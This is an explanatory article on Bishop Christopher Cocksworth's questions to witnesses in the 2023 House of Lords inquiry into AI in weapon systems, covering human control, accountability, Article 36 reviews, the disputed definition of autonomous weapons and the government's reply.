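# Christopher Cocksworth and the House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems

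## Cocksworth, the committee and the policy it examined

In 2023 a select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, examined the use of artificial intelligence in weapons. Christopher Cocksworth, then Bishop of Coventry, was one of its thirteen members. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, and the government replied in February 2024. The hearings, report and reply all focused on how much of a decision to attack a commander may hand to a machine, and what people must still do themselves to make the attack lawful and ensure that someone is accountable for it.

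### Cocksworth and the bishops' seats

Cocksworth's background is in theology and the training of clergy. He became a priest in 1989, served as chaplain of Royal Holloway and Bedford New College, University of London, and in 2001 took charge of Ridley Hall, a theological college in Cambridge. He became Bishop of Coventry in 2008, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Dean of Windsor* (2023), which announced his move to the chapel at Windsor Castle. His interest in war and peace predates the inquiry. He spoke for the bishops in the Lords on foreign policy, and Church of England in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry, the Rt Revd Dr Christopher Cocksworth* lists conflict resolution and reconciliation among his political interests. German bombers destroyed Coventry's medieval cathedral in November 1940, and its successor runs a ministry of reconciliation. At Cocksworth's farewell service,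 the cathedral's dean credited him with taking that ministry to heart, according to Coventry Cathedral's *A farewell to Bishop Christopher* (2023).

Twenty-six bishops, known as the Lords Spiritual, sit in the House of Lords because the Church of England is the established church, with the monarch as its Supreme Governor. The House of Lords rulebook reserves five of the seats for the archbishops of Canterbury and York and the bishops of London, Durham and Winchester. The other 21 go to bishops of the remaining dioceses, mainly by seniority. Coventry carries no automatic seat, so Cocksworth waited four years for his, until November 2012, according to UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Coventry*. Church of England in Parliament's *Lords Spiritual* describes the bishops, who claim no electoral mandate, as an independent voice that seeks to speak for people of all faiths. Some peers think 26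 is too many, but in March 2025 the House rejected a proposal to keep only five, as Church Times' *Peers reject cutting number of Bishops in the Lords* (2025) reported.

### How the inquiry worked

The committee on AI in weapon systems was a special inquiry committee. Unlike most Lords select committees, which are permanent, the House appoints these to study a single subject, and they dissolve once they have reported. Peers submitted 20 proposals for 2023, and four went forward, including the one on weapons from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) sets out the selection criteria: a subject should draw on members' expertise, complement the work of committees in the elected House of Commons, cut across government departments and be manageable within a year.

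The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023 to "consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems, and to make recommendations", according to the motion in Parallel Parliament's copy of that day's official record, *Tuesday 31st January 2023* (2023). The motion gave the committee power to call for witnesses and documents, appoint specialist advisers and meet outside Westminster. It also set a deadline of 30 November. The advisers were Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

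Lord Lisvane chaired the committee. He is a crossbencher, a peer with no party, and a former Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official. The House also appointed four Labour peers, four Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats, one other crossbencher and Cocksworth. Several members had run parts of the system they were examining. Lord Browne of Ladyton had been Defence Secretary, and Lord Houghton of Richmond had been head of the armed forces. Lord Sarfraz replaced Viscount Camrose in March, and Lord Mitchell and Lord Triesman had also joined by the last hearing.

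A committee of this kind begins with a public call for written evidence, then questions witnesses in hearings and publishes the transcripts. This one held thirteen public sessions. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that the last, on 7 September 2023, ended at question 190 and that the witnesses included James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Lisvane, writing during the inquiry, described the contributors as AI professionals, academics, international lawyers, retired officers and civil servants, and people from industry. The members also visited Cambridge and Scotland.

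The inquiry's balance drew complaints from opposite directions. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had submitted evidence, objected that the members came "entirely from the core of the UK's political and military establishment" and that some struggled with the technology. In the Lords debate on the report, which Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) reproduces, Houghton called some of the witnesses "technical doom-mongers", and Lord Hamilton of Epsom wondered why the committee had heard so many people from the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Both complaints may be fair, since a panel with many insiders spent much of its time listening to sceptics. Drone Wars UK still judged the result a thorough examination and a detailed critique of government policy.

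After the hearings end, the members agree a report, and the government must reply to it. The report on AI in weapon systems contained 36 conclusions and recommendations. Ministers normally reply within two months, but this reply appeared on 21 February 2024, almost three weeks late. They need not accept any of the recommendations, and they rejected several. The committee's influence rests on the evidence it puts on record and on the embarrassment a weak reply causes ministers.

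Cocksworth was a member of the committee from 31 January to 6 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's register, and left the Lords on that last day to become Dean of Windsor. Colleagues who stayed to the end served until 23 November, as UK Parliament's *Lord Houghton of Richmond* shows for Houghton. Cocksworth was a member throughout the hearings, but he left 17 days before the committee wound up and more than three weeks before the report was published. The report's list of members, which Parallel Parliament's *Lord Bishop of Coventry Alert Sample* quotes in part, still includes "Lord Bishop of Coventry". He could not speak when the House debated the report in April 2024, and the Bishop of Newcastle spoke from the bishops' bench that day.

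### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, put simply, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. According to UK Parliament's transcript, the roboticist Noel Sharkey gave the committee nearly the same definition and traced it to the United States. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, offered a similar one at the first session. According to UK Parliament's record of her evidence, it covers air-defence systems on warships and active protection systems on tanks, which shoot down incoming projectiles. It also includes landmines, as a very rudimentary case.

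Hamilton's example in the debate was Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships at close range. A crew can operate it by hand or leave it to identify approaching threats and open fire by itself. It meets the definition only when it operates by itself, so autonomy depends on how people use a weapon as well as on how engineers built it. A weapon can also meet the definition without artificial intelligence, as a mine does. AI widens the range of things a weapon can look for. An older system reacts to speed or heat, whereas a drone with image-recognition software can search a road for a particular type of vehicle. The exact boundary of the definition was in dispute throughout the inquiry.

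Officers and engineers often describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon can't attack without permission. A drone's software may mark a vehicle on a screen, but the drone launches no missile until an operator approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless somebody intervenes, as when an officer watches an automatic ship-defence gun and can switch it off. The second arrangement works only if the officer has enough time to intervene. If he has two seconds to notice a mistake, he will hardly ever manage to stop the gun.

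A third term, meaningful human control, describes the quality of the human decision, which neither phrase does. It requires people to keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough power over it, to be responsible for what it does. An analyst who approves a hundred machine-generated targets in an hour without seeing the evidence for any of them is in the loop, but she has little control. She is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. A commander who releases a weapon for twenty minutes over an empty stretch of sea, knowing what it will strike and able to recall it, may have better control without approving any individual shot. Laura Nolan, a software engineer and Stop Killer Robots member, was among the witnesses who told the committee that such control must always be present, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never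 be given control over combat decisions Lords told*.

The legal terms come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war. The two rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. A weapon that recognises army lorries by their shape could break this rule by attacking an aid convoy that uses the same model. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, a radar on the roof of a block of flats may be a lawful target when the building is empty but an unlawful one when families are asleep inside. An autonomous weapon makes that judgement harder because the commander may have to make it before the weapon has found its target.

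States check new weapons against these rules in an Article 36 review, which takes its name from an article of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that is developing or buying a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers of a drone that homes in on radar signals, for instance, might clear it for use against warships at sea and rule it out over a city, where a hospital or an airport could stand beside the transmitter. (A British campaign group on weapons has also taken the name Article 36.)

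### "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible"

The committee set out to test the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy published in June 2022 alongside a wider defence AI strategy, 18 months before the committee's report. The policy has outlasted the government that wrote it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025), the Commons Defence Committee had seen no sign in January 2025 that the new Labour government planned any major departure from the earlier defence AI documents.

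The Ministry of Defence (MoD) policy starts from an analogy with electricity. The ministry argues that people planning a large military system first decide what they want, then deal with the hazards in design, manufacture, use and disposal. They do not begin by asking whether electricity makes the system unsafe. The ministry proposes to treat AI the same way. It will not discard ideas "when they are still on the drawing board", and it does not rule out AI in weapons, though it accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly.

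Five ethical principles govern that process, and they apply to office software as much as to missiles:

- Human-centricity: staff must assess a system's effects on everyone it touches, and the ministry expressly includes the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: there must be clear lines of accountability from development to decommissioning. The designated duty holder should not accept a system without being satisfied of having control in proportion to the risk.
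- Understanding: the people who work with a system must know enough about its purpose, its limits and the ways it can fail. Some machine-learning systems resist full explanation, so the ministry asks for the ability to audit either the system or its outputs.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must look for skewed data and unintended harm, including harm that emerges when a system learns or moves to a new setting.
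- Reliability: a system must perform as expected within tested limits and withstand cyberattack.

The ministry consulted more than 100 experts over more than 18 months to produce these general principles. It also convened an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members included academics, officials and Richard Moyes of the group Article 36. The panel helped with the principles but, according to an annex, took no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject that most concerned the Lords.

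The ministry's central requirement is "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This can mean live supervision, or setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand, with nobody in or on the loop when it fires. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. The ship's defences may have to detect the threat and fire faster than any person could react, and the crew could die if live supervision were required. The ministry would decide the right degree of control case by case. Its default is "human-machine teaming", since it does not accept that a more autonomous weapon is necessarily more capable.

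The policy also includes a pledge that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapon systems and does not intend to develop any. The ministry calls weapons unacceptable if they would identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, so how much the pledge excludes depends on what counts as appropriate. A gun like Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, but it can pass the ministry's test because people chose where and when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. It is sensible to treat a ship's last line of defence differently from a drone hunting people in a town. But outsiders cannot tell from the pledge which weapons it excludes, because the ministry itself decides what involvement is appropriate.

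Campaigners had made that objection before the inquiry began. When the Liaison Committee recommended the subject, it noted that the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign and its members had criticised the lack of information on how the ministry would determine the right involvement. Christian Enemark, a witness in June 2023, was more hopeful. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he told the inquiry that the government had made a good start and that the concept might gain some traction, but he too thought somebody still had to work out what it meant.

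## The questions he put to witnesses

Many of Cocksworth's questions between March and September 2023 concerned that unfinished work. He asked who would be responsible if a weapon went wrong, and what the ministry's principles would require of the people who build and operate one. He often asked two or three questions at once, which let witnesses choose which to answer, and they left some of the harder ones unanswered.

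### Law and accountability

The committee heard three lawyers at its first session, on 23 March: Noam Lubell of the University of Essex, Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London, and Georgia Hinds of the Red Cross. After Lubell advised members not to rush into defining autonomous weapons, Cocksworth asked at question 3 whether lawmakers could manage without an agreed definition. According to the published transcript, the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), Lubell replied that a treaty on one category of weapon would certainly need one. He preferred to clarify what existing humanitarian law requires of any weapon, with or without AI, starting with how much human supervision is needed. Hinds wanted a broad definition because she feared that rules confined to weapons "completely outside human control" would cover little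 more than science-fiction robots. Their disagreement about definitions rested on a larger one about whether new law is needed.

Lubell thought AI in weapons probably did not require new law. He saw a weapon with AI as a tool that performs a task people have set, and said existing rules already forbid releasing one that attacks indiscriminately. He also thought calling for new law was risky, because it would concede a gap that others could exploit during the years a treaty takes to negotiate. He expected any treaty to be so general that states would still have to work out what human involvement means for a swarm of drones or a target-recognition program. Hinds agreed that existing law applies, but she wanted more specific rules because states had spent nearly ten years in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) disagreeing about what that law requires. The Red Cross wanted to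 ban weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and weapons that target people, and to limit the rest by type of target, place and duration.

Lubell also explained how responsibility would work under the present rules. If an AI-guided weapon hits a clinic, investigators first ask whether the commander used it unlawfully or against its operating instructions. If so, the commander is responsible. If not, they look for a mechanical failure, such as a loose wire, and then for a software fault or a situation new to the system. If they still can't explain the strike, the armed forces must withdraw the weapon, and anyone who knowingly keeps using it is accountable for what it does next. The state remains responsible whether or not any individual is found to be.

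At question 13 Cocksworth asked whether such methods would last, given the pace of change. Lubell and Murray thought they would, as long as the systems stay "narrow", meaning they carry out tasks people set and do not set their own. Hinds was less confident. She had pointed out that criminal law usually requires intent, and that a system that keeps learning may do something nobody intended without having malfunctioned. An enemy may also feed it false signals. Tracing a fault to a programmer is difficult too, because many people write the code and each may see only a small part of it.

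Hinds's argument is stronger on individual guilt. Lubell's procedure deals well with a second unexplained strike, because by then someone has chosen to keep using a suspect weapon. After the first strike, there may be no individual to prosecute, only a state to hold liable. Hinds mentioned a proposal to deem certain developers or operators responsible in advance, but left open whether that would be fair to them or acceptable to armed forces.

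The assurance from Lubell and Murray also depended on AI staying narrow, which Cocksworth had reason to doubt by 11 May. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had just publicly warned about AI, and an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems*, Drone Wars' commentary on the first hearing, had described the committee as unlikely to ask why governments did not slow development. Lord Fairfax raised the letter in April, and Cocksworth returned to it with Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war at King's College London. Cocksworth asked whether general intelligence was closer than people had thought, and whether anyone was preparing for it. Freedman told the committee that teaching people to judge a system's output critically was more realistic than stopping development. He added that limits on computing power,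 electricity and microchips might bring progress to a peak, which they have not done in the three years since. He did not discuss what armed forces should do if general systems arrived.

The other half of question 13 was moral. Cocksworth had heard in Hinds's evidence an objection to killing being "franchised to machines", and he asked whether the committee should address it. Lubell called the ethical questions huge. He argued that self-driving cars and traffic-management systems will involve more life-and-death decisions than military AI, so society should debate them all together. Murray said that ethics was above his pay grade. Hinds talked about accountability, but earlier in the session she had given the Red Cross's view that letting a machine select a person to kill removes human agency from the decision, even if the target is lawful, and that better technology can't fix this. Lubell's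 comparison is useful but incomplete, because a weapon, unlike a traffic system, may be working as intended when it kills someone. Lord Browne remarked a few minutes later that armed forces train people to use lethal force.

On 29 June, Cocksworth returned to the law, asking about draft articles on autonomous weapons that the United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries had put forward. Christian Enemark had distinguished between rules that judge a weapon by its results and rules that require a human agent, and Cocksworth asked whether the articles focused too much on results. Enemark told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the articles do refer to the intentions of commanders and operators, but that they only interpret existing law and have no legal force of their own.

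Laura Nolan objected, more practically, that the articles call for a commander to foresee whether an attack will do excessive harm to civilians, although the weapon will choose the exact target, time and place. Cocksworth then asked whether operational guidance of this kind was the right approach at all. Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher who also worked with the Stop Killer Robots campaign, replied that without a binding treaty, guidelines "are merely self-referential and act on trust". She disagreed with Lubell, who thought detailed guidance was what was missing.

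### Companies as a moral check

Cocksworth had read an MoD policy statement suggesting that work with private firms acts as a moral check on the ministry, because the firms will refuse to take part in anything they disapprove of. On 20 April, at question 36, he asked four witnesses whether they agreed. He also asked what they thought of a "digital Hippocratic oath" for technologists, an idea that had come up in evidence.

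James Black of RAND Europe, a research institute, said that employees of large technology companies had protested against Pentagon contracts, but shareholders still wanted profits. Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then at the technology company Fujitsu, rejected the ministry's idea outright. He told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that whoever wrote it should read the last 300 or 400 years of corporate history, beginning with the East India Company. He cited the economist Milton Friedman's argument that a business's moral responsibility is to its shareholders. Dear added that companies take up social and environmental causes because their customers care, which is the profit motive again, and that it would be unwise to outsource ethics to them.

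Cocksworth clarified his question, asking, "I do not mean 'rely', but is there a part to play?" The correction was fair, because Dear had argued only against letting companies set the ministry's morals, and a company can refuse a bad contract without being fit to do that. In his second answer, Dear said companies would have a huge part in deploying the technology once the ministry started spending on AI instead of talking about it. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, agreed with Dear and recalled that Google had set up an ethics board and soon shut it down.

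Courtney Bowman spoke for Palantir, an American data company that works with armed forces, as its head of privacy and civil liberties. He agreed that governments should not outsource morality, but he described "mission-oriented" companies that treat responsibility as part of an effective product and want to work in defence with the right partners under the right circumstances. This came closest to the role Cocksworth had in mind. Bowman was also describing his own employer, and he gave no example of work that Palantir had turned down.

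Other sessions produced better evidence. Nolan said in June that she had left Google because it insisted on pursuing Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, so some engineers do act on conscience. Freedman recalled that Google and others had wanted nothing to do with the military a decade earlier, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, but that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made people see why defence mattered. He also said that Elon Musk had restricted Ukraine's use of his Starlink satellites for attacks into Russian territory. Companies can therefore restrain a government at war, but they may do so because of the public mood or one owner's foreign policy, so a ministry would be rash to count this as an ethical safeguard. None of the four witnesses took up the idea of a Hippocratic oath.

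### Keeping control of a faster machine

On 25 May, Cocksworth chaired the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in Lisvane's absence. The witnesses were the computer scientist Muffy Calder, Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, and Jurriaan van Diggelen, who led research on human-machine teams at the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. Cocksworth began by describing how he uses his car's satnav. He said he sometimes follows a direction he doubts, and at other times decides that the satnav is always wrong and ignores it. He asked whether this "bias to believe" was a serious concern in weapons and what anyone could do about it.

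Calder began by asking where in a system the AI sits and where the human agency is. AI that runs the air conditioning worried her much less than AI that controls the firing. Ramchurn then set out three difficulties with meaningful human control:

- Reaction time: a machine can decide in a fraction of a second. He thought it irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside it at that pace.
- Complacency: a drone pilot gets tired and lets the machine handle the low-risk decisions. When a dangerous one suddenly arrives, the pilot is unprepared for it.
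- Influence: shopping and film sites already shape what people choose by what they offer them. An operator may likewise believe a choice is free when a machine has steered it.

More time would help with the first of these but do little for the third. An officer with an hour to study a list of targets is still choosing from a list that software drew up. Lord Triesman had seen the same pattern when he ran a trading floor at an investment bank. His traders moved very quickly to particular solutions without, as far as he could see, deeply understanding the algorithms.

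Cocksworth next asked how people could keep any meaningful control at speed. Van Diggelen proposed "prior control", in which a person makes the decisions beforehand, in the planning phase, rather than in real time as events unfold. The planner thinks through what might happen and gives the machine a directive for each case, in a kind of contract. The machine then acts alone and follows the relevant directive when a case arises. An officer might, for instance, tell a drone to attack radars inside a marked area, hold fire if civilian vehicles approach, and return if it loses contact. People in teams routinely give one another instructions like these.

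Prior control answered Cocksworth's question about speed, but it requires the planner to foresee both how the situation will develop and how the machine will behave in it. Browne objected that some algorithms behave differently in seemingly identical circumstances. Ramchurn agreed that a system may fail to recognise the situation it is in, or respond to it unexpectedly. Van Diggelen himself said that an enemy will try to do things the system has not trained for. He wanted people to keep any decision that affects human values, may have legal consequences and was not part of the plan. The drone would therefore have to recognise such a case, and Ramchurn had said that this kind of recognition may fail.

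Van Diggelen thought designers could help reduce over-reliance by making a machine alert its operator when its output is uncertain or its input is unlike its training data. Over time the operator would develop "calibrated trust" and learn when to step in. A satnav built this way would warn the driver that it did not recognise the road. Nolan, who gave evidence a month later, was less hopeful. She said researchers have ways to reduce automation bias but that eliminating it is probably unrealistic. The week before, she had introduced a bug into her own code by accepting a bad suggestion from ChatGPT. She added that people are very poor at supervising a machine that is usually right, because the work is so dull, and advised giving them an active part in it. Her point counts against any design in which the operator mostly waits for a warning.

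Later in the session Cocksworth asked whether existing law was sufficient, but neither Ramchurn nor van Diggelen said whether it was. Ramchurn talked about how hard it would be to reach agreement. When Lord Grocott pressed him on whether new rules were needed, he replied that nobody could police them, since almost anyone can write software. Van Diggelen thought some civilian rules might carry over to the military, such as a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine.

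Cocksworth, joining the hearing from Kenya on 11 May, had also asked Freedman about speed. Several witnesses had warned that fast systems could escalate a conflict before anyone understood the other side's intentions, and he asked how to reduce that risk. Freedman distinguished deliberate escalation, which a government chooses because it is losing or hopes to win, from accidental escalation, which results from confusion or planted falsehoods. He said new technology generally leaves commanders better informed, though mistakes can do more harm when people trust the system. Cocksworth found this "in many ways reassuring", though Freedman had described the danger more than how to reduce it. In April, Payne had described a less comforting war game in which teams of people and machines faced each other. Neither side knew how much the other had handed over to automatic systems, so each had reason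 to strike first, and the conflict escalated rapidly. A single tabletop exercise proves little, but this one identified a cause of escalation that better information about the battlefield would not remove.

Cocksworth asked his sharpest question on 29 June, when he interrupted an exchange between Lord Houghton and Enemark. Houghton had proposed proceeding cautiously until machines might one day make judgements of distinction and proportionality. Enemark replied that only humans can make such judgements, so no one would ever prove that machines could. Cocksworth asked whether Enemark meant this was impossible *a priori*, on philosophical grounds alone. Lisvane then called on Nolan, who had been waiting to speak, and the question was dropped.

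In March Lubell had treated the obstacle as technological: no present system can weigh military advantage against civilian harm, so using one for that purpose would be unlawful for now. That restriction could end when the technology improves, whereas Enemark's objection would still apply. Enemark did not get the chance to argue for it. Nolan offered a third reason when Browne asked a more technical version of the question. She said the military value of an attack depends on the wider campaign, which a weapon in the field has no information about. Hers is the most concrete of the three objections, but an army could try to meet it by giving the weapon more information.

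### What ministers could tell him

The witnesses at the last hearing, on 7 September, were James Cartlidge, the procurement minister; Paul Lincoln, the MoD's second permanent secretary; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command. At question 176 Cocksworth asked how the ministry trains people to work with autonomous weapons, including weapons that keep learning after deployment. Cartlidge gave the example of the Phalanx gun. Cocksworth replied that the human role there looked fairly straightforward, and asked again about operators whose systems include AI.

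Lincoln told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that, as with any weapon, people would train until they were confident with their equipment, and the ministry would have to certify it as safe and reliable. He said that if machine learning led a weapon to do something substantially different, the weapon would need a new Article 36 legal review. Copinger-Symes said the armed forces trained routinely, from individuals up to large groups, and that the most senior officers and officials met about every six weeks to learn about leading in a digital age. Neither man described a course for operators of a weapon that learns.

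Cocksworth then asked how long an Article 36 review takes. Copinger-Symes said they would have to come back to him, and Lincoln said it varied from case to case. Later in the session Cartlidge, reading a note from his officials, said that an urgent review could be very quick and that a review of a complex weapon could take far longer. He was not sure that the ministry had a database of average times.

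This was the most useful factual question Cocksworth asked that day. A conventional missile needs its main review once, before it enters service. A weapon that changes in the field may need a new review whenever its behaviour shifts. If each review takes months, commanders must either stop using the weapon or use an unreviewed version. Yusef had asked a related question in June, about how far a weapon can update itself and still be the one the lawyers reviewed. Copinger-Symes said the ministry was looking at assessments in the field, but admitted, "We are probably not there yet".

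Cocksworth's other subject was the ministry's five ethical principles. He said witnesses had generally respected them but kept asking how they would work in practice, and he wondered whether the ministry needed help. Cartlidge answered by describing a visit to Salisbury Plain, where he had met a builder, a management consultant and two teachers from Ukraine who were about to go to the trenches after six weeks' training. He concluded that there was a moral duty to arm one's friends and to defend oneself. The story was moving but had little to do with how an engineer should apply a principle about bias.

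Cocksworth asked again at question 187, and also asked about any system the ministry had for testing its own performance. This time Lincoln answered that officials were writing a joint service publication, an internal rulebook the ministry uses to put policies into effect. It would require developers to build the principles into their systems and to carry out a hazard analysis covering the use of AI and possible failures in the data. A verification process would follow, and the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre would check for consistency across the department. This was the clearest account Cocksworth got of how engineers would come to apply the principles. But the rulebook was still in preparation 15 months after the ministry had published the principles, so Lincoln had no results to report.

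Cocksworth suggested that the ethics panel, or a body like it, might help judge whether practice matched principle. "I am sure we can reflect on that, Lord Bishop," Lincoln replied. The panel had met five times since March 2021. Shortly before the hearing ended, Cartlidge volunteered that he had asked whether the panel included any clergy. He said one member, Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at Portsmouth, had been a Royal Air Force chaplain.

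## Human control and the definition of autonomous weapons

At the September hearing, the ministry had left open which weapons count as autonomous and how much control people must keep over them. Two of the committee's recommendations addressed these questions. In February 2024 the government rejected the recommendation on definition. It responded to the one on human control mostly by restating its existing policy, though it accepted related points about accountability and training.

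### A definition for policy

In 2023 the Ministry of Defence had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee wrote in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a web summary of its findings, that it found this surprising. It thought the lack of a definition made it harder for the UK to form meaningful policy and take a full part in international talks. Other states and organisations had adopted flexible definitions that did not depend on any one technology, and the committee saw no good reason why the UK could not do the same.

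*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) reprints the two definitions the committee wanted ministers to adopt "without further delay". A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention" from its operator. A partially autonomous one has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying or intercepting a target. The committee proposed both definitions because a weapon can be autonomous in some functions but not others. A drone that finds vehicles by itself but waits for permission to fire would be partially autonomous.

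The Ministry of Defence once defined "autonomous" systems as those able to understand "higher-level intent", which no weapon at the time could do. In 2018 an earlier Lords committee asked the government to convene military and AI experts to agree on a new definition, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. In June 2023 Enemark called the UK "a bit of an international outlier". He thought officials felt awkward about using the term "autonomous weapons systems" at all, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

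There was a reasonable case against adopting any definition. Lubell told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that most definitions would cover weapons in service since the 1980s, such as missiles that home in on radar. He also thought they emphasised autonomy when the real concern was AI. Murray gave an example that a definition might miss, in which software could select a target from intelligence data and pass it to an ordinary fighter jet, whose pilot then attacks it. The jet is not autonomous, but software has made the most important decision, which is what to attack. The committee's category of partial autonomy would cover this case only if the "system" includes the software as well as the jet.

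In its evidence to the inquiry, the ministry had raised a different worry, that a narrow definition would soon go out of date. The committee responded by defining weapons by what they do and accepting that the wording might change. One of its members argued in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) that even a provisional definition would at least show what the government currently thought, which people outside government otherwise had to guess.

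In its reply, the government said it respected the committee's argument but did not intend to adopt an official definition "at this time". It held that humanitarian law already forbids the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee. It dwelt on the risk that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons, while Russia was at war in Ukraine and potential adversaries had made no similar commitments. It also objected that the proposed definitions depend on what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls people place on it, so a ban based on them might cover a system that never acts autonomously in practice. In the House of Lords debate in April, the minister repeated that because the law already covers these weapons, "defining them will not strengthen their lawful use".

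The technical objection has some force, but a drafter could meet it with a few extra words, for instance by applying the definition only while a weapon is operating in its automatic mode. The legal argument misses the committee's purpose. Parliament could learn from a definition, but not from humanitarian law, which weapons the ministry has promised not to build. The government conceded that the committee was not using the definition to seek a ban, and the United States has a definition but has not accepted a ban. Hinds had also shown the committee how to separate a definition from a ban. The Red Cross defines the weapons broadly but seeks to prohibit only a much smaller class, so a warship's air defences can meet the definition and stay legal. Computer Weekly reported that Lisvane told the House he had heard the government's case but was "not convinced".

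### How to class the Phalanx gun

The Phalanx gun shows what the disagreement means in practice, because in automatic mode it fires at incoming missiles without waiting for anyone's approval.

That makes Phalanx fully autonomous under the committee's definition, provided that "lethal force" means force capable of killing, which is the more natural reading. If the phrase means force aimed at people, the definition excludes Phalanx, because the missiles it targets have nobody aboard. The gun may even count as fully autonomous while the crew are operating it by hand, since it could still fire by itself. This oddity underlies the government's technical objection.

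James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, read the American definition to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 7 September. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" from a human, including weapons that a person supervises and can override. Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, and a supervised one as long as the crew can stop it. The American definition does not include the word "fully", but it describes something very close to what the committee would call a fully autonomous weapon.

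Cartlidge maintained that Phalanx is not fully autonomous, because a commanding officer has to judge that the situation calls for it and have it switched on. He said it would be fully autonomous if it "could just choose to come on and engage". Lord Fairfax asked about a weapon that complied with the law but had no human involvement, "like Phalanx is once it is turned on". Cartlidge replied that the gun only had elements of autonomy. Paul Lincoln, the senior official beside him, added that people had programmed the situations in which it would fire. He said the key thing about a fully autonomous weapon was that no human would be accountable for it.

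Both the committee's definition and the American one concern what a weapon does after activation, so neither excludes Phalanx just because a person switches it on. Under Cartlidge's test, only weapons that activate themselves are fully autonomous, and few commanders would want those. Lincoln's test excludes even more weapons. If humans are always accountable for what British forces do, as the government holds, then no British weapon could be fully autonomous under that test, whatever it did.

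Later in the hearing, Fairfax described an attack by a huge swarm of small drones, in which a British officer releases a defensive swarm that then decides for itself how to fight the attackers. Cartlidge stressed that this was hypothetical, but thought the defensive swarm would arguably be acceptable if programmers had set tight limits on it. Such a swarm might well be lawful and sensible, but if the pledge not to possess fully autonomous weapons allows it, the pledge excludes very little. Cartlidge had good reasons to think Phalanx acceptable, because it has strict limits, a narrow purpose and an officer who decides when to use it. He could have given these as reasons to permit Phalanx without denying that it is an autonomous weapon.

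### Control from design to use

The committee recommended that the government build in human control "at all stages of a system's lifecycle, from design to deployment", and above all when a weapon selects and attacks targets. It also asked the government to commit to meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon the UK deploys. The committee wrote that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It argued on moral and legal grounds that people must remain the moral agents in an attack, and that a court or a commander must be able to establish who is answerable for it.

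For example, engineers designing a drone that hunts tanks would decide what it may attack and what it will do when it is unsure, such as holding fire and asking an operator. They would also need to know what data it was trained on. Lieutenant General Copinger-Symes told the committee that software trained only on pictures of tanks against dark-green European landscapes may fail to recognise one in a desert. The ministry could add artificial images with other backgrounds, but he agreed with Lord Browne that nobody can remove bias altogether. The committee also warned that when the ministry buys a model from someone else, it may be unable to inspect the training data.

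Testers then have to find the conditions in which the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, and tell the people who will use the drone. During deployment, a commander limits where and for how long it may fly and what it may attack, and keeps it away from places like those where it did badly in tests. The operator needs enough training to understand these limits and enough confidence to overrule the drone.

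During the attack, somebody has to follow what the drone is doing and be able to stop it in time. Even that may not be enough if the operator approves each strike by reflex. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) raises this danger in discussing American policy, which refers to human "judgment" where the committee refers to control.

The government replied that it was already committed to meaningful human control, which it exercises "through context-appropriate human involvement". It fully agreed that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It also accepted the recommendation on training, but said that an operator needs less technical knowledge than a software engineer. It listed controls before an attack (such as testing and operator training), during it (such as monitoring) and afterwards (such as investigations), but did not set a minimum level of control for any stage.

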